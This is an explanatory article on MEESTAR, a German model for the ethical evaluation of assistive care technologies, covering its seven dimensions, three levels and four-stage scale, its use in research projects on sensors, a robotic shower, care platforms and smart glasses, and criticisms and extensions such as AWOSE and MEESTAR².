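# MEESTAR in use: how the ethics evaluation model co-written by Karsten Weber was applied, extended and criticised

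## What MEESTAR is and what its authors claimed for it

MEESTAR is a German model for finding and grading ethical problems in assistive technology, such as fall sensors, emergency-call systems or devices that monitor a patient's blood pressure at home. The name stands for *Modell zur ethischen Evaluation sozio-technischer Arrangements*, a model for the ethical evaluation of socio-technical arrangements. The theologian Arne Manzeschke, who led the work, wrote it with the philosopher Karsten Weber, Elisabeth Rother, and Heiner Fangerau, who works on the history and ethics of medicine. They published it in 2013. Research projects on assisted living, nursing technology and digital health have since used it, mostly in workshops. Users and critics disagree about whether it serves to judge a technology or only to describe its problems, how it handles conflicting values, and whether it suits AI systems.

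### A study for the research ministry

The model came out of German policy on ageing. Ambient assisted living (AAL) means technology in the home or its surroundings that helps people, mainly older people, to live independently. In their introduction to the collection *Technisierung des Alltags*, Weber, Frommeld and colleagues (2015) recall that companies tried to sell "smart home" products in the 1990s with little success, probably because the products were expensive and complicated and nobody badly wanted what they did. Interest revived once German politicians took demographic change seriously and saw more people needing care, with fewer workers to pay for it or provide it. The Federal Ministry of Education and Research (BMBF) then funded the development of assistive systems. It also funded research on their social and ethical effects, because such systems deeply affect relations between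 older people and their relatives, nurses and doctors.

The ethics study was part of this accompanying research. VDI/VDE Innovation + Technik commissioned it for the ministry's AAL programme, and it ran from January to October 2012. In *Ethische Fragen im Bereich Altersgerechter Assistenzsysteme*, Manzeschke, Weber and colleagues (2013) wrote that they wanted to identify the main ethical problems, drawing on the projects then receiving funds, on interviews and focus groups, and on theory. They also wanted to give developers, providers and users a tool for spotting and working on such problems themselves. Besides MEESTAR, they produced fifteen ethical guidelines and a list of "tipping points" at which a helpful arrangement turns into a burden.

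The commission had a commercial side too. In his chapter in Maring (2015), *Vom Praktisch-Werden der Ethik in interdisziplinärer Sicht*, a collection on putting ethics into practice, Manzeschke writes that early attention to ethics was also supposed to raise acceptance among users and lower the barriers to market entry. He admits that ethicists who accept such an invitation risk serving as a fig leaf, but he replies that an ethics which keeps its distance from practice has hardly any effect. The reply is fair, but it does not reduce the risk.

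Sources give two accounts of where the seven ethical headings came from. According to Grüber and Loevskaya (2020), in *Instrumente für die ethische Reflexion über Technik im Alter*, who draw on a 2015 text by Weber, the ministry set three of them, care, participation and safety, and the team identified the other four during the work. In the 2013 summary, Manzeschke and colleagues trace all seven to their theoretical work and a series of qualitative interviews. Both accounts can be true if the theory and interviews supported the three headings the ministry had supplied. The difference still matters a little, because care, participation and safety are goods that an assistance system is meant to deliver, whereas privacy and justice, two of the headings the team added, are areas where such a system is more likely to leave somebody worse off.

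### Seven dimensions, three levels, four stages

A MEESTAR evaluation always covers a whole socio-technical arrangement, not just a device. The arrangement includes a particular person who needs help, the people and organisations around them, and the mix of human and technical support meant to meet that need. The same fall sensor can be harmless in one flat and objectionable in another, so the group needs to know a good deal about the case before it starts, including who pays, what happens if the system fails, which data leave the flat and who responds to an alarm.

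The seven headings are called dimensions. The table gives each in a line, with one of the questions that the authors attach to it.

| Dimension | What it covers | One of the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Looking after people who can no longer fully look after themselves, in a way that serves their own wishes | When does well-meant care become patronising? |
| Autonomy | Setting one's own aims in life, with help in pursuing them where necessary | How can one support people whose ability to decide has come into doubt? |
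| Safety | Protection from harm, and also the feeling of being safe | What if a system increases the feeling without increasing the protection? |
| Justice | Fair access to assistive systems and a fair division of their cost, within and between generations | Who gets a system, and who pays how much? |
| Privacy | A sphere of life free from observation and interference, which is wider than control over data | How can one protect the privacy of people with cognitive impairments? |
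| Participation | The rights, goods and contacts that let a person live among others | Which forms of participation does the technology obstruct? |
| Self-conception | How people see and judge themselves, for instance as old or ill | What pressure comes from prevailing images of medically or technically supported ageing? |

The group examines each dimension from three viewpoints, which the model calls levels. On the individual level, the group thinks first of the person who will use the system. Manzeschke, in a chapter in Maring, recommends also imagining the case from the viewpoint of relatives, nurses, neighbours and the family doctor. On the organisational level, the group usually starts with whoever offers the system and considers what that organisation owes to everyone with a stake in it. On the social level, the group imagines that the system is used everywhere and sets the standard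 for what counts as proper help, then looks for the problems that would follow. The team took this division from the ethics of technology and business, where it is common to hold companies as well as individuals responsible, and to treat how people want to live together as a political question.

The third axis is a scale of ethical concern with four stages:

- **Stage I:** the application is ethically harmless.
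- **Stage II:** it raises ethical concerns, but practical measures can deal with them.
- **Stage III:** it is highly sensitive and demands either permanent attention or a decision not to introduce it.
- **Stage IV:** it should be rejected on ethical grounds.

Manzeschke (2015), in *Ethische Herausforderungen technologischen Wandels*, adds what the stages mean in practice. Stage I fits a device that takes over a function nobody found troubling before and raises no new concerns itself. For stage II he mentions informing the user, an off switch and data protection. Stage III requires more laborious measures, or waiting until the risk is easier to estimate. These descriptions mix how serious a problem is with how much work it would take to contain it. A group that settles on stage III also still has to make the main decision, whether to take those measures or wait.

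With seven dimensions on three levels, a full evaluation of one application requires 21 judgements, each assigning one of four stages. The result is a profile of grades, and MEESTAR has no rule for adding them up. Manzeschke and colleagues expected that an evaluation would very rarely place a whole system on a single stage. More often, it would show where the conflicts lie and which dimensions they involve. They noted that the dimensions can conflict with each other, and Weber later developed an extension, MEESTAR², to address this.

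### A scale from genetics, used differently

The MEESTAR team adapted the model's four stages from a scale for judging gene and cell therapy in humans, which Jörg Hacker, Trutz Rendtorff and Patrick Cramer published in 2009. The team kept the idea of escalating concern but changed the procedure. Users of the older scale compared cases by first defining the unproblematic intervention and then distinguishing it from increasingly problematic ones. In MEESTAR, the group assesses the situation it has been given under one dimension and on one level, assigns a stage, and moves on to the next combination, without comparing the situation to a hypothetical alternative.

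The role of the lowest stage also changed. For genetic interventions, the unproblematic case was the reference point for all others. With assistive technology, that case hardly seemed to exist. When Manzeschke and colleagues had focus groups grade a sample application, the participants always used stages II to IV too, and the team concluded that a rating of stage I alone was unlikely in real use. This evidence is modest, since it comes from a few groups and a model still under construction, but it suggests that people given the scale will not approve a system without scrutiny.

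A grade still holds only for a limited period, because the person's health, the circle of helpers, the technology and the law all change.

### A structured discussion without a score

The team made fairly modest claims for MEESTAR. It is meant to give people an overview of the ethical problems in one concrete case and to guard against blind spots, and its three levels are meant to make them take up standpoints other than their own. Because a user may grade a problem quite differently from a developer, Manzeschke and colleagues ask participants to disclose their perspective and recommend interdisciplinary workshops that bring several perspectives together. In their view, the reflection becomes deep enough only when participants weigh arguments for and against each other across the seven dimensions.

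They were just as explicit that MEESTAR gives no quantitative result, though figures can enter the discussion, and that its verdicts have no general or timeless validity. When values compete, the people involved have to negotiate the balance afresh each time. The team also wanted the evaluation repeated as a project develops, including after installation, when problems may appear that nobody foresaw during planning.

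Manzeschke explains in his chapter in Maring that the team chose not to produce a simple checklist with a points total because it would have let developers soothe their consciences or hand their responsibility to somebody else. The team wanted participants to start from their own moral intuition and experience, which the ethicist mainly helps to order, rather than deduce verdicts from ethical principles. Manzeschke argues that a project team feels far more bound to deal with a problem it has recognised for itself than with one an outsider has pointed out. This claim about how developers behave is plausible, but only what projects did afterwards could confirm it.

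MEESTAR still draws on ethical theory. Grüber and Loevskaya list discourse ethics among its sources, which ties the validity of norms to open argument among those affected. They also list Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's four principles of biomedical ethics: autonomy, beneficence, avoiding harm and justice. Two of the four reappear by name among MEESTAR's seven dimensions. Participants therefore reach their own judgements within a set of topics determined by principles.

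In another chapter of the same 2015 collection, Weber and Alena Wackerbarth warn against treating stage I as a certificate of harmlessness, and say that MEESTAR does not exist to award seals of approval. They also respond to an objection to participatory methods in general, that anyone who looks for compromise between competing moral claims has no principles. They partly accept it, replying that people might do without compromise in the best of all possible worlds, but that it is unavoidable in the real one.

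### Why the scale has no positive stage

One of the four stages is neutral and three are negative, so a system cannot earn a positive grade, however much good it does. Manzeschke and colleagues base this on what they call the minimum ethical demand, that assistive systems should do no harm, or only slight harm. The scale secures that minimum, and a system's benefits should not be weighed directly against its problems.

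The team does consider benefits outside the grading. It allows slight harm if the people affected agree to it and a weighing of harm and benefit shows that they gain more than they lose. The group therefore records how serious each problem is before the people concerned decide whether the gain is worth it. During the grading, a company cannot answer an objection about privacy by saying that its product prevents accidents. It has to reduce the loss of privacy, or openly describe the loss and obtain consent to it.

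Under the rule, a MEESTAR profile is one-sided by design, because its twenty-one grades record what is wrong with an arrangement but not why anyone wanted it.

### A sensor in the home

Suppose an 84-year-old woman lives alone, has fallen twice and wants to stay in her flat. Motion sensors in every room learn her routine. If she does not move for several hours, they alert her daughter and a care service. The grades below are invented, and another group could defend different ones.

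On the individual level, care seems to be the strong point, since help will come sooner. But the daughter may ring less often once her phone tells her that all is well, so the group settles on stage II and proposes that the family agree to keep up the calls. Privacy is harder to rate, because the record shows when the woman sleeps, how often she goes to the bathroom and whether she has visitors. Stage II may be enough if she understands this and can switch the sensors off, but if she has early dementia, her informed consent becomes doubtful and the group moves to stage III. Her autonomy suffers less obviously, as she starts getting up on time to avoid setting off an alarm. Manzeschke and colleagues warn of people adapting to a machine's rhythms in this way, and the group chooses stage II on condition that she can set the alarm thresholds herself.

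The sensors also record the nurse, whose movements in the flat become data about an employee. The family had not thought of this issue, which arises on the organisational level. On the social level, the issue is justice, because households with little money will go without such systems if they have to buy them privately. The example has now covered five of the 21 judgements.

The sensors might well save the woman's life after a third fall, but that benefit does not move privacy from stage III to stage II. Using sensors in fewer rooms or storing no history might. If she can still decide, she may also accept the remaining loss of privacy because staying at home matters more to her. The record then includes both the loss and her reasons for accepting it.

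Manzeschke and colleagues observe that a person in this position in a sense gives up her privacy to live at home, and that this also restricts her autonomy. Yet they add that staying at home can count as a higher form of autonomy if the alternative is a care home. The grading deals only with the case as it stands, so the group can consider the care home only afterwards, when it weighs what it has found. At this second step, Weber and Wackerbarth expect the people involved to compare technical with non-technical help, permanent with temporary solutions, and systems that need a lot of data with those that need little, and to state what each option would cost. If the woman's memory gets worse or her daughter moves away, the grades no longer apply and the group has to start again.

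## How research projects used the model

Most teams that used MEESTAR did so in a workshop, and few described the workshop in enough detail for others to repeat it. N. Jankowski and S. Gallinger published one of the fullest descriptions in 2018, from a project on monitoring patients to prevent pressure sores. Grüber and Loevskaya quote it at length in their 2020 review of ethics instruments for the Institut Mensch, Ethik und Wissenschaft (IMEW), a Berlin institute that was looking for ideas for its own tool.

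### Thirteen people at the Technical University of Berlin

The organisers first presented the model and a scenario showing how people would use the monitoring system. They then formed three interdisciplinary groups and assigned each a different level (individual, organisation or society). The groups considered the first prototype and the ideas behind it under each of the seven dimensions, and wrote the problems they found on index cards in one or two keywords each. They then sorted the problems into the four stages. Everyone met again to hear which problems each group had found and where it had placed them in the model. Finally, the participants clustered related problems, and these clusters were meant to be the project's starting point for solutions.

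Dividing the levels among groups makes the 21 judgements manageable, since each group makes only seven. But the levels are meant to get participants to change standpoint, and dividing them weakens this effect, because a participant who spends the session thinking about society considers the individual level only when another group presents its cards.

Seven women and six men took part: two project leaders, five research staff, three students and three people with an interest in the project. None was described as a patient, nurse or relative, although one of the three interested people may have been one. So a group drawn largely from the project and the university judged a system that would watch over patients in bed and send nurses to them. They could try to imagine how a nurse would see the system, but there may have been no nurse present to correct them.

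### A robotic shower in Frankfurt

Researchers in the European project I-SUPPORT used the model with the technology's intended users. The project was developing a robotic shower for people who can no longer wash themselves, with a motorised chair and a soft robotic arm that the user controls by voice, gesture or remote control. Klein and Schlömer report in *A robotic shower system* (2017) on four focus groups that their team at Frankfurt University of Applied Sciences held with 14 older adults and 9 professional caregivers.

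The first three groups consisted of older people living at home, caregivers, and a mixture of residents and staff in a nursing home. After looking at pictures and a mock-up of the shower and discussing the dimensions, each participant had three sticky dots to place on the ones that mattered most for this system. The totals were:

| Dimension | Dots from older users | Dots from caregivers |
|---|---:|---:|
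| Autonomy | 9 | 8 |
| Self-conception | 7 | 0 |
| Privacy | 4 | 4 |
| Care | 4 | 1 |
| Safety | 3 | 8 |
| Participation | 2 | 0 |
| Justice | 1 | 6 |

Older users placed 30 dots and caregivers 27, so the columns are roughly comparable. Both cared about autonomy. Self-conception got seven dots, all from older users, six of them from the group living at home and one from the nursing home. Justice got nearly all its dots from caregivers, who mostly meant that people without much money should get the shower too. The numbers are tiny, but this is the best argument in any of these projects for mixing participants, because a workshop with only one of the groups would have missed or nearly missed a value that the other raised.

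The dots are also a poor measure of what people consider necessary. Older users gave safety three dots, but in the discussions they treated it as something the shower had to have. Reading only the totals could have misled a team.

The conversations were more useful to the developers than the voting. Klein and Schlömer were surprised by how much some older participants liked the idea of a machine, which would let them wash without anyone watching. Others wanted a person there. The caregivers explained what else they do during a shower: they talk to someone who may see no one else that day, encourage her to wash her own face, and look for the first signs of pressure sores. A robotic arm could wash her well without doing any of this. This is a problem with the whole arrangement, the kind MEESTAR is meant to reveal, and an engineer testing the arm would probably not have found it.

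The team assigned stages only in a fourth group, which it added after one of MEESTAR's developers had given the team a workshop on the model. This group consisted of nursing-home residents and concentrated on the individual level. The residents put the shower at stage II on all seven dimensions, which does not help a developer decide what to work on first. The caregivers did not take part, so their worries about fair access and job losses had no effect on the grades.

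Some participants also had trouble with the vocabulary. The facilitators explained the dimensions in simple language but had the impression that the meanings blurred as the session went on. This may have happened with self-conception, since the discussion under that heading was largely about easy controls, friendly colours and pleasant background noise. These features do affect whether a shower makes somebody feel like an invalid, but some of the seven dots may have been votes for a shower that is easy to use. Grüber and Loevskaya pick out the same dimension when they say that MEESTAR's descriptions demand a lot from participants.

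The three-hour sessions tired some people, especially those who lived in the nursing home. Klein and Schlömer recommend everyday language and more attention to time, and they planned a standardised questionnaire for the next stage of the project. D. Kiemel and K. Brukamp used a different method in a project on a robotic assistant for people with the nerve disease ALS. According to Grüber and Loevskaya, a workshop first produced terms such as help, quality of life and equality, and the researchers then matched these to MEESTAR's dimensions. This way, participants do not have to learn seven definitions before they can raise concerns.

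### Three functions of a care platform in Gelsenkirchen

The project PIQ (*Pflege im Quartier*, care in the neighbourhood) ran from 2016 to 2019 in four parts of Gelsenkirchen, in western Germany. It worked on a platform and a mobile app to connect people in need of care with relatives, nurses and volunteers. In *Using MEESTAR to Identify Ethical and Social Issues*, Wutzkowsky and Böckmann describe the work at about the halfway point and openly say that they departed from the usual workshop.

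One project team made MEESTAR a step in software development. The team first interviewed nursing services, people in need of care, relatives and others, and accompanied mobile carers on their rounds. It turned what it learned into requirements, then worked through scenarios, using the model's levels, dimensions and questions to find conflicts. For each conflict it wrote more specific questions, set out risks and benefits, and looked for a remedy, repeating the process if problems remained. The team used a workshop only to check the findings, with participants from ethics, medical informatics and social science.

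Location tracking shows how this worked. The app can send the position of a user's phone to people with permission to see it, which helps if somebody gets lost. The team applied MEESTAR's general question of when well-meant care becomes patronising by asking whether tracking serves the safety of the person being tracked or the peace of mind of the relative. It listed surveillance by authorised people among the risks, and greater mobility and independence among the benefits. It chose a solution that lets users switch tracking off and limit it to certain people and times. Anyone who looks up a location has to give a reason, and the user can read a log of every search. The team assigned location tracking to stage II.

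The second function was an online marketplace where neighbours and volunteers could offer help. Somebody might use it to get close to vulnerable people and harm them, so the team made participation optional and had an organisation supervise it. This was rated stage III, which requires permanent attention under the model.

The third was a drug-safety check, which could have warned users of dangerous interactions when they imported a medication plan. The team feared that a frightened user would stop taking a medicine without asking a doctor. It assigned the function stage IV and left it out until someone could find an acceptable way to build it. This is the clearest case in these projects of a high grade coinciding with a decision not to build something. Wutzkowsky and Böckmann do not say whether the grade prompted the decision or merely recorded it.

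The team also set risks beside benefits, which broke the original rule that benefits stay out of the grading. This seems to have helped in the tracking case, because the team could see what was worth keeping and aim its controls at the misuse. But the grades are harder to interpret. Three questions about autonomy, including how to obtain valid consent, were graded stage I, "completely harmless", even though the team listed measures for each, which places them in stage II by the model's definitions. The team seems to have graded what was left of these problems after the measures, in which case someone reading only the grades would not learn that there had been a problem.

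The findings at this point rested on expert knowledge, and the workshop that checked them was also made up of specialists. Focus groups with users were still to come. Their absence matters most for the drug warning, since a patient might well have wanted the information and regarded not getting it as a loss of autonomy. Future users would also have been the obvious people to ask about two questions on self-conception that the team left ungraded, namely whether they would come to depend on the system and whether they would change their behaviour because of it.

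### Five workshops and a set of printed characters

ADAMAAS was a project on smart glasses that guide older people and people with disabilities through everyday tasks, education or work. Its team repeated the MEESTAR evaluation during the project, as Weber and his co-authors had wanted. Strenge and Schack (2019), in *AWOSE*, report that the team held five half-day workshops over three years, with an average of nine to ten participants from the project partners and stakeholder groups. They fed the results into AWOSE, their method for building ethical concerns into software development.

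Looking back, Strenge and Schack found that the list of relevant issues had become fairly stable after the third workshop. One workshop would have been too few, and the fifth probably added little to the list, which is useful to know when planning a budget. But this was one project, and the list may have stabilised either because the group had found nearly everything or because people with similar backgrounds had run out of things to notice. Strenge and Schack insist on a sufficiently large and varied set of participants. Even a stable list needs to be reviewed when the design changes, and the later workshops gave the team a chance to do that.

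To keep users in mind, the team handed out printed personas, which are detailed descriptions of invented people who stand for larger groups. Some represented possible wearers of the glasses, and others represented people the glasses would affect indirectly, such as a wearer's supervisor. For two of the three planned uses, the team based the personas on survey data. For the third, researchers wrote them from their own observations and assumptions and asked the partner organisation's human resources department to check them.

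A persona reminds an engineer that the wearer may be anxious or slow to read, and it takes very little work. But it cannot object to anything, and whatever its writers did not know about such people will also be missing from the discussion. In the case without survey data, the check came from a department that manages staff, not from future wearers.

The original publications on MEESTAR give no rule for disagreements about a grade, so the team also had to set its own. Participants first tried to reach agreement through discussion. If that failed, the highest grade chosen by anyone in the group counted. One nurse could therefore overrule nine engineers who saw less of a problem. This protects minority views well, but only if the people who hold them are invited to take part. It also means that a severe grade may reflect one person's view, which readers cannot know unless the team records the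 disagreement.

These projects graded different things, so a stage II in one cannot be compared with a stage II in another. The groups in Berlin and in ADAMAAS graded individual problems, the residents in Frankfurt graded a whole system under each dimension, and the PIQ team graded conflicts together with their solutions.

### Intensive care and dementia

In two further projects, the people most affected were often unable to join a long discussion. ACTIVATE, led from the University of Lübeck, developed a way for intensive-care patients to communicate while doctors and nurses wean them off a ventilator. A breathing tube prevents these patients from speaking, so they turn a ball-shaped device to choose items such as "pain" from a menu. Although MEESTAR came from home care, the team chose it because it knew of no better alternative for hospital technology. The team combined MEESTAR with the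 Socratic approach, a question-based method for examining the ethics of health technologies, and drew on several kinds of data instead of a single workshop. The project's advisory board included patient representatives.

The project's main lesson for MEESTAR is that people who speak on a patient's behalf can usually identify what the patient needs but are less reliable in judging how much each need matters, which is what a grading exercise is meant to establish. The early interviews showed that patients needed to express physical symptoms directly, to find out where they were and what was happening, and to contact relatives. Relatives and health professionals confirmed most of these needs but thought some of them less important.

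The team expected its combination of methods to reveal problems with the system early enough to change the design. The University of Lübeck reported in *ACTIVATE project*, its notice of the project's completion, that the demonstrator was finished but a clinical field trial was still to come, so the assessment up to then concerned expected use on the ward.

The published record of insideDEM contains only a plan for the ethics work. Kernebeck, Holle and colleagues (2019), in *A Tablet App– and Sensor-Based Assistive Technology Intervention for Informal Caregivers*, set out the protocol for testing a tablet app and a sensor bracelet with 20 pairs, each consisting of a person with dementia and the relative who cares for them at home. The app helps relatives understand behaviour such as restlessness or screaming. The protocol includes a MEESTAR workshop with stakeholders, project partners and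 advisory board members, followed by a written report, but no findings from the workshop. It also leaves open whether the stakeholders would include relatives or people with dementia, who would wear the bracelet. The project is evidence that researchers regarded MEESTAR as a natural choice for dementia technology, but not that the model worked there.

### What the workshops were for, and who was in them

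Grüber and Loevskaya searched the literature for experience with ethics instruments in nursing and medicine and found about 200 articles on the wider subject. MEESTAR was the best known of the instruments and the one research projects used most often. In *READY?*, Lienenbrink, Behrens and colleagues also call it particularly widespread in Germany. But Grüber and Loevskaya could rarely find out which steps a workshop had followed or how long it had taken. Researchers in the Bermuda project, for example, used MEESTAR to write guidelines on technology for people with dementia. Grüber and Loevskaya could not establish how, and suspected that the model had served as a sort of checklist, which its authors had wanted to avoid.

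The reviewers acknowledge a further gap in the record. Experience with an instrument reaches the journals only if somebody studies it, so a search like theirs would miss a care home that used MEESTAR without a researcher present, whether or not it was happy with the model.

Project teams mostly wanted a first overview of the ethical issues, a shared vocabulary and greater awareness among their own members, and they generally reported achieving this. Since the people reporting had usually run the exercise themselves, this is weak evidence that it improved the technology. Grüber and Loevskaya conclude that the aim was more to sensitise and empower participants than to decide whether to use a technology. They also quote Manzeschke's remark that, according to workshop feedback, practising a common ethical perspective sometimes helped to hold a project together. This benefits the research consortium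 more than patients who did not take part.

The reviewers observe that patients and relatives are under-represented in ethical reflection on technology generally. They suggest this may be one reason people often assume that patients have the same interests as nurses or as their own families. The dots from Frankfurt and the interviews in ACTIVATE count against that assumption.

I-SUPPORT was the most participatory of these projects, judging by who assigned the grades. PIQ asked users what they needed but left the ethical analysis to experts, while ADAMAAS involved stakeholders and supplemented them with personas. In Berlin, most of the participants came from research. None of the published accounts describes users deciding whether a system or function should go ahead. Some of this work can fairly be called participatory if the word means that users had a say in what counted as a problem, not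 that they shared control over the result.

More users can take part in workshops, at least in some places. Lienenbrink and colleagues developed READY?, a question catalogue and workshop for institutions that are considering care robots, and tested it with 35 people in four institutions. Each workshop lasted four hours, longer than the sessions that had tired people in Frankfurt. In a home for older people, four of the twelve participants were residents' representatives, and a facility for people with disabilities included representatives of both residents and relatives. The hospital sent eleven people, from the nursing director to the data protection officer, and the home-care service sent four, but neither group included a patient.

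## Does MEESTAR judge or only describe, and how does it weigh conflicting values?

Manzeschke calls MEESTAR a model for ethical "deliberation" in the title of his chapter in Maring, although the model's own name contains the word "evaluation". An evaluation ends with a verdict on a technology, while deliberation may only give people a better understanding of it. Grüber and Loevskaya found more learning than deciding in the projects, and add that authors do not make clear that such a discussion can lead to a concrete decision.

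Several critics want more than this, but they want different things. Strenge and Schack complain that MEESTAR identifies problems but gives engineers no guidance on what to do about them. Franke, Nass and colleagues (2021), in *Implementation of Assistive Technologies and Robotics in Long-Term Care Facilities*, object that it has no ethical position of its own, which leaves participants to assign grades without a standard. Weber himself later addressed conflicts between the dimensions, for which the original model has no rule. Solving one of these problems can leave the others unsolved. For example, a team might agree that privacy matters more than safety in a particular case and still not know what to change in the software.

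### Grades without a standard

If one group rates a bed sensor at stage II and another rates the same sensor at stage IV, MEESTAR provides no basis for saying which group is mistaken. This is what Franke and colleagues mean when they call it a procedural model, a way of bringing different ethical positions together.

They propose their own standard, based on human dignity. By this standard, technology in care is acceptable if it enables every person to live up to a responsibility towards themselves and others, which comes from God or from reason. They follow Kant in calling a person autonomous when she recognises by reason what she ought to do and makes it her own aim, rather than when she gets what she wants. This probably explains why they list autonomy among the things MEESTAR neglects, although it is one of the model's seven dimensions. Their standard also requires that technology not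 isolate people or make human contact anonymous. They apply it to an imagined care home with 61 beds, whose managers want to buy a robot that lifts residents from bed to wheelchair. They find the robot more likely to be acceptable because it does physical work.

The best reply comes from discourse ethics. Klein and Schlömer report that Weber declines to assign MEESTAR to any one theory and suggests using it as a discursive method. On this view, a judgement is justified if it holds up in open argument among the people it affects, so MEESTAR is not missing a standard. An ethicist who brings a finished standard deprives those people of that argument. Some residents and nurses will not believe that duties come from God, and others will not accept Kant's ethics. Franke and colleagues treat religious and secular foundations as equally legitimate, so they too would need a way for people with different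 foundations to reach a common judgement about the robot. MEESTAR is also not quite as neutral as they make it sound, because the minimum demand behind its scale is itself a moral position.

But the reply works only if the people affected take part and can speak freely. If a dozen researchers agree on stage II, their agreement shows only what they think and carries little authority in discourse ethics. The Berlin workshop was closer to this than to an open argument with patients and nurses. The discursive defence therefore supports the model better than it supports the way some projects have used it.

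Weber's side is also weak where it connects ethics with acceptance. In their chapter in Maring, he and Wackerbarth list what different people hope to get from assistive systems: lower costs, relief for overworked nurses, care in thinly populated areas, an independent life at home, and new markets for German industry. The interests behind these hopes often conflict. Unless somebody resolves or at least moderates these conflicts, they argue, companies may develop products that users reject. Franke and colleagues rightly answer, in effect, that acceptance is not enough for an ethical evaluation. People accept arrangements because they have no alternative or know too little about them, and a manufacturer and a care provider can settle their differences at a resident's expense. Discourse ethics can distinguish such a bargain from agreement based on reasons, but readers of a workshop report cannot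 tell which occurred if it records only that the stakeholders agreed.

### From a list of problems to a design

Strenge and Schack write that after a MEESTAR workshop, engineers still do not know what to do or avoid in their daily work. They also write that the model covers only negative effects, has no procedure for handling disagreement between raters, and leaves out animals, plants and the environment.

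MEESTAR's seven dimensions, three levels and four stages help participants find and grade problems, but not work out how to solve them. Weber and his co-authors did want participants to go on to look for solutions. They could answer that they wrote the model for many kinds of technology and could hardly specify solutions in advance.

AWOSE adds that step with a worth map, a type of diagram from the work of the British design theorist Gilbert Cockton. "Worth" here means anything good that would motivate people to buy, learn, use or recommend a system. The map has layers of boxes, with arrows from components to features, from features to qualities, and from qualities to worth. For the smart glasses in ADAMAAS, a chain might start with a database about the wearer, which makes it possible to adapt the instructions. Adapted instructions are easier to follow, so the wearer can learn a task with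 less help from a teacher.

Strenge and Schack add the ethical problems from the MEESTAR workshop to the map as a bottom layer. The participants meet again and draw arrows linking each problem to the relevant parts of the system. For example, if a privacy problem concerns only one way of storing the data, the developers can choose another and keep the adaptive instructions. At the end of each short development cycle, the developer reports what the outstanding features would cost, a "worth designer" updates the map, and the customer chooses what comes next.

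The map also helps the team decide what to test. If wearers might come to rely on the glasses instead of learning the task, the team can regularly compare how well wearers work with and without the glasses. This is more useful than a stage II rating on a card, because the team can find out whether the problem has occurred.

AWOSE adds the missing benefits but does not cancel harms against them. Under AWOSE, developers must prevent or mitigate ethical problems and may also create worth. They weigh the remaining harm against what the system achieves only if that harm is tolerable. This is close to the two steps intended for MEESTAR. However, the arrows have no weights, and the customer, whose role is similar to a product owner's in a software company, chooses the features. A wearer who disagrees with how the customer has weighed harms and benefits can object at a workshop but does not make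 the choice.

Strenge and Schack extend the analysis to environmental matters such as sustainable production, operation and maintenance. The lack of an environmental heading among MEESTAR's original seven is especially awkward for a discursive ethics, because the environment cannot take part in a workshop. Someone has to speak on its behalf, and participants have no clear reason to do so under the original headings.

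When AWOSE's developers published the method, they had used the whole of it only in their own project. They report promising results and satisfied stakeholders, but no comparison with a team that held the same workshops without the maps.

### Nine people for stage II and one for stage IV

Under AWOSE's rule, the highest grade counts when discussion fails to produce agreement. Suppose ten people discuss whether the smart glasses should keep a record of a worker's mistakes so that the instructions can adapt. Nine choose stage II because they think access controls will deal with the problem. The tenth, who represents the workforce, chooses stage IV because they think a supervisor will eventually ask to see the record. If nobody changes their mind, the problem gets stage IV. Strenge and Schack say that problems with critical ratings should not make it into the finished system, so the glasses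 could not keep the record.

A majority vote would have produced stage II. So would an average, which comes to 2.2, although averaging makes little sense because the stages only describe levels of severity in order. The group could also have settled on stage III, which nobody had argued for. The AWOSE rule has a good deal in its favour compared with these methods, because the tenth person may be the only one in the room who knows how supervisors behave, and a vote would have ignored that knowledge.

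The rule gives the same power to somebody who has misunderstood the system or wants to stop the project for another reason. It also makes severe grades more likely in the large and varied groups that Strenge and Schack want, even if the technology stays the same. If each participant had an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly insisting on stage IV, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 40 per cent in a group of ten and 64 per cent in a group of twenty. The true figures would probably be lower, because real participants influence each other and discussion will correct some mistakes.

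The rule is cautious only if leaving a feature out is safe, and MEESTAR has no grade for the harm an omission can do. Without the record, for example, the glasses might keep giving a worker with a learning disability instructions she cannot use. The team in Gelsenkirchen faced a similar choice over its drug warning.

Before applying the rule, a group would do well to ask whoever gave the highest grade what change would lower it. If the record stayed on the glasses and the worker could delete it, perhaps the tenth person would accept stage II, and the group would have a better design. If no change would help, the participants disagree about what workers are owed, and applying the rule would decide the grade without settling who is right.

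### Who chooses the dimensions

Weber's own criticism of the model concerns an earlier stage of the process. Strenge and Schack report that, in his 2018 text on the extended model, he acknowledged that the preset dimensions and what participants already associate with them might influence their judgement. Somebody who sees "safety" on a poster will look for safety problems, and a worry that fits none of the seven dimensions may never come up.

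Weber suggested finding the dimensions for each project through value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and colleagues developed. Researchers using it identify the people a system affects and what each could gain or lose, then link these benefits and harms to values and the values to design choices. They combine conceptual, empirical and technical research. A MEESTAR workshop could then start from headings drawn from the project itself. Weber also recognised that many projects would lack the resources for this. It would not remove the influence entirely either, because researchers would still have to turn what they heard into a short list of headings.

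Strenge and Schack are less worried about overlap between the dimensions, because they think the dimensions mainly serve to start a discussion and that some overlap and fuzziness makes it livelier. AWOSE keeps the seven dimensions by default and lets a team adjust them with methods that need fewer resources. In one of these, called laddering, an interviewer asks someone which feature of a product matters to them, then keeps asking why until the person has no further reason to give. In another, people complete sentences about what is most important to them.

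The Frankfurt focus groups suggest an even simpler remedy. Klein and Schlömer expected that a shower robot might raise issues outside the list, so they invited participants to add their own concerns and values. All the groups discussed relations between people and robots and relations between people. One caregiver insisted that the user must control the machine and not the other way round. The researchers also noticed that much of what participants said under autonomy was about choice, such as when to shower and for how long. Participants raised these points despite the seven headings, but they might not have done so if nobody had asked.

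A group can also begin without any headings. In moral case deliberation, which Grüber and Loevskaya describe as common in Dutch clinics, a care team starts from a concrete case and its members' own values. This avoids steering the members with a list, but if they all forget justice, nobody reminds them of it. MEESTAR's dimensions were meant to prevent such omissions, so a list with room for additions seems a sensible compromise.

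### When two dimensions pull apart

Weber published his extension, MEESTAR², in 2016. According to Klein and Schlömer, its main point is that the dimensions may not be equally important and may conflict with each other. Drawing on the 2018 text, Strenge and Schack say that a project can also replace the default dimensions. Neither account includes a formula or a fixed order of priority. As they describe it, the extension makes the model more flexible and conflicts more explicit, but people still have to resolve those conflicts through discussion.

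This fits what some projects were already doing. Grüber and Loevskaya note that some studies ranked the dimensions by importance and ethical urgency, while the Berlin workshop treated all seven alike. A ranking helps a team decide where to spend its time. It is less helpful when two dimensions conflict, because a value can be more important in general and still have to give way in a particular case.

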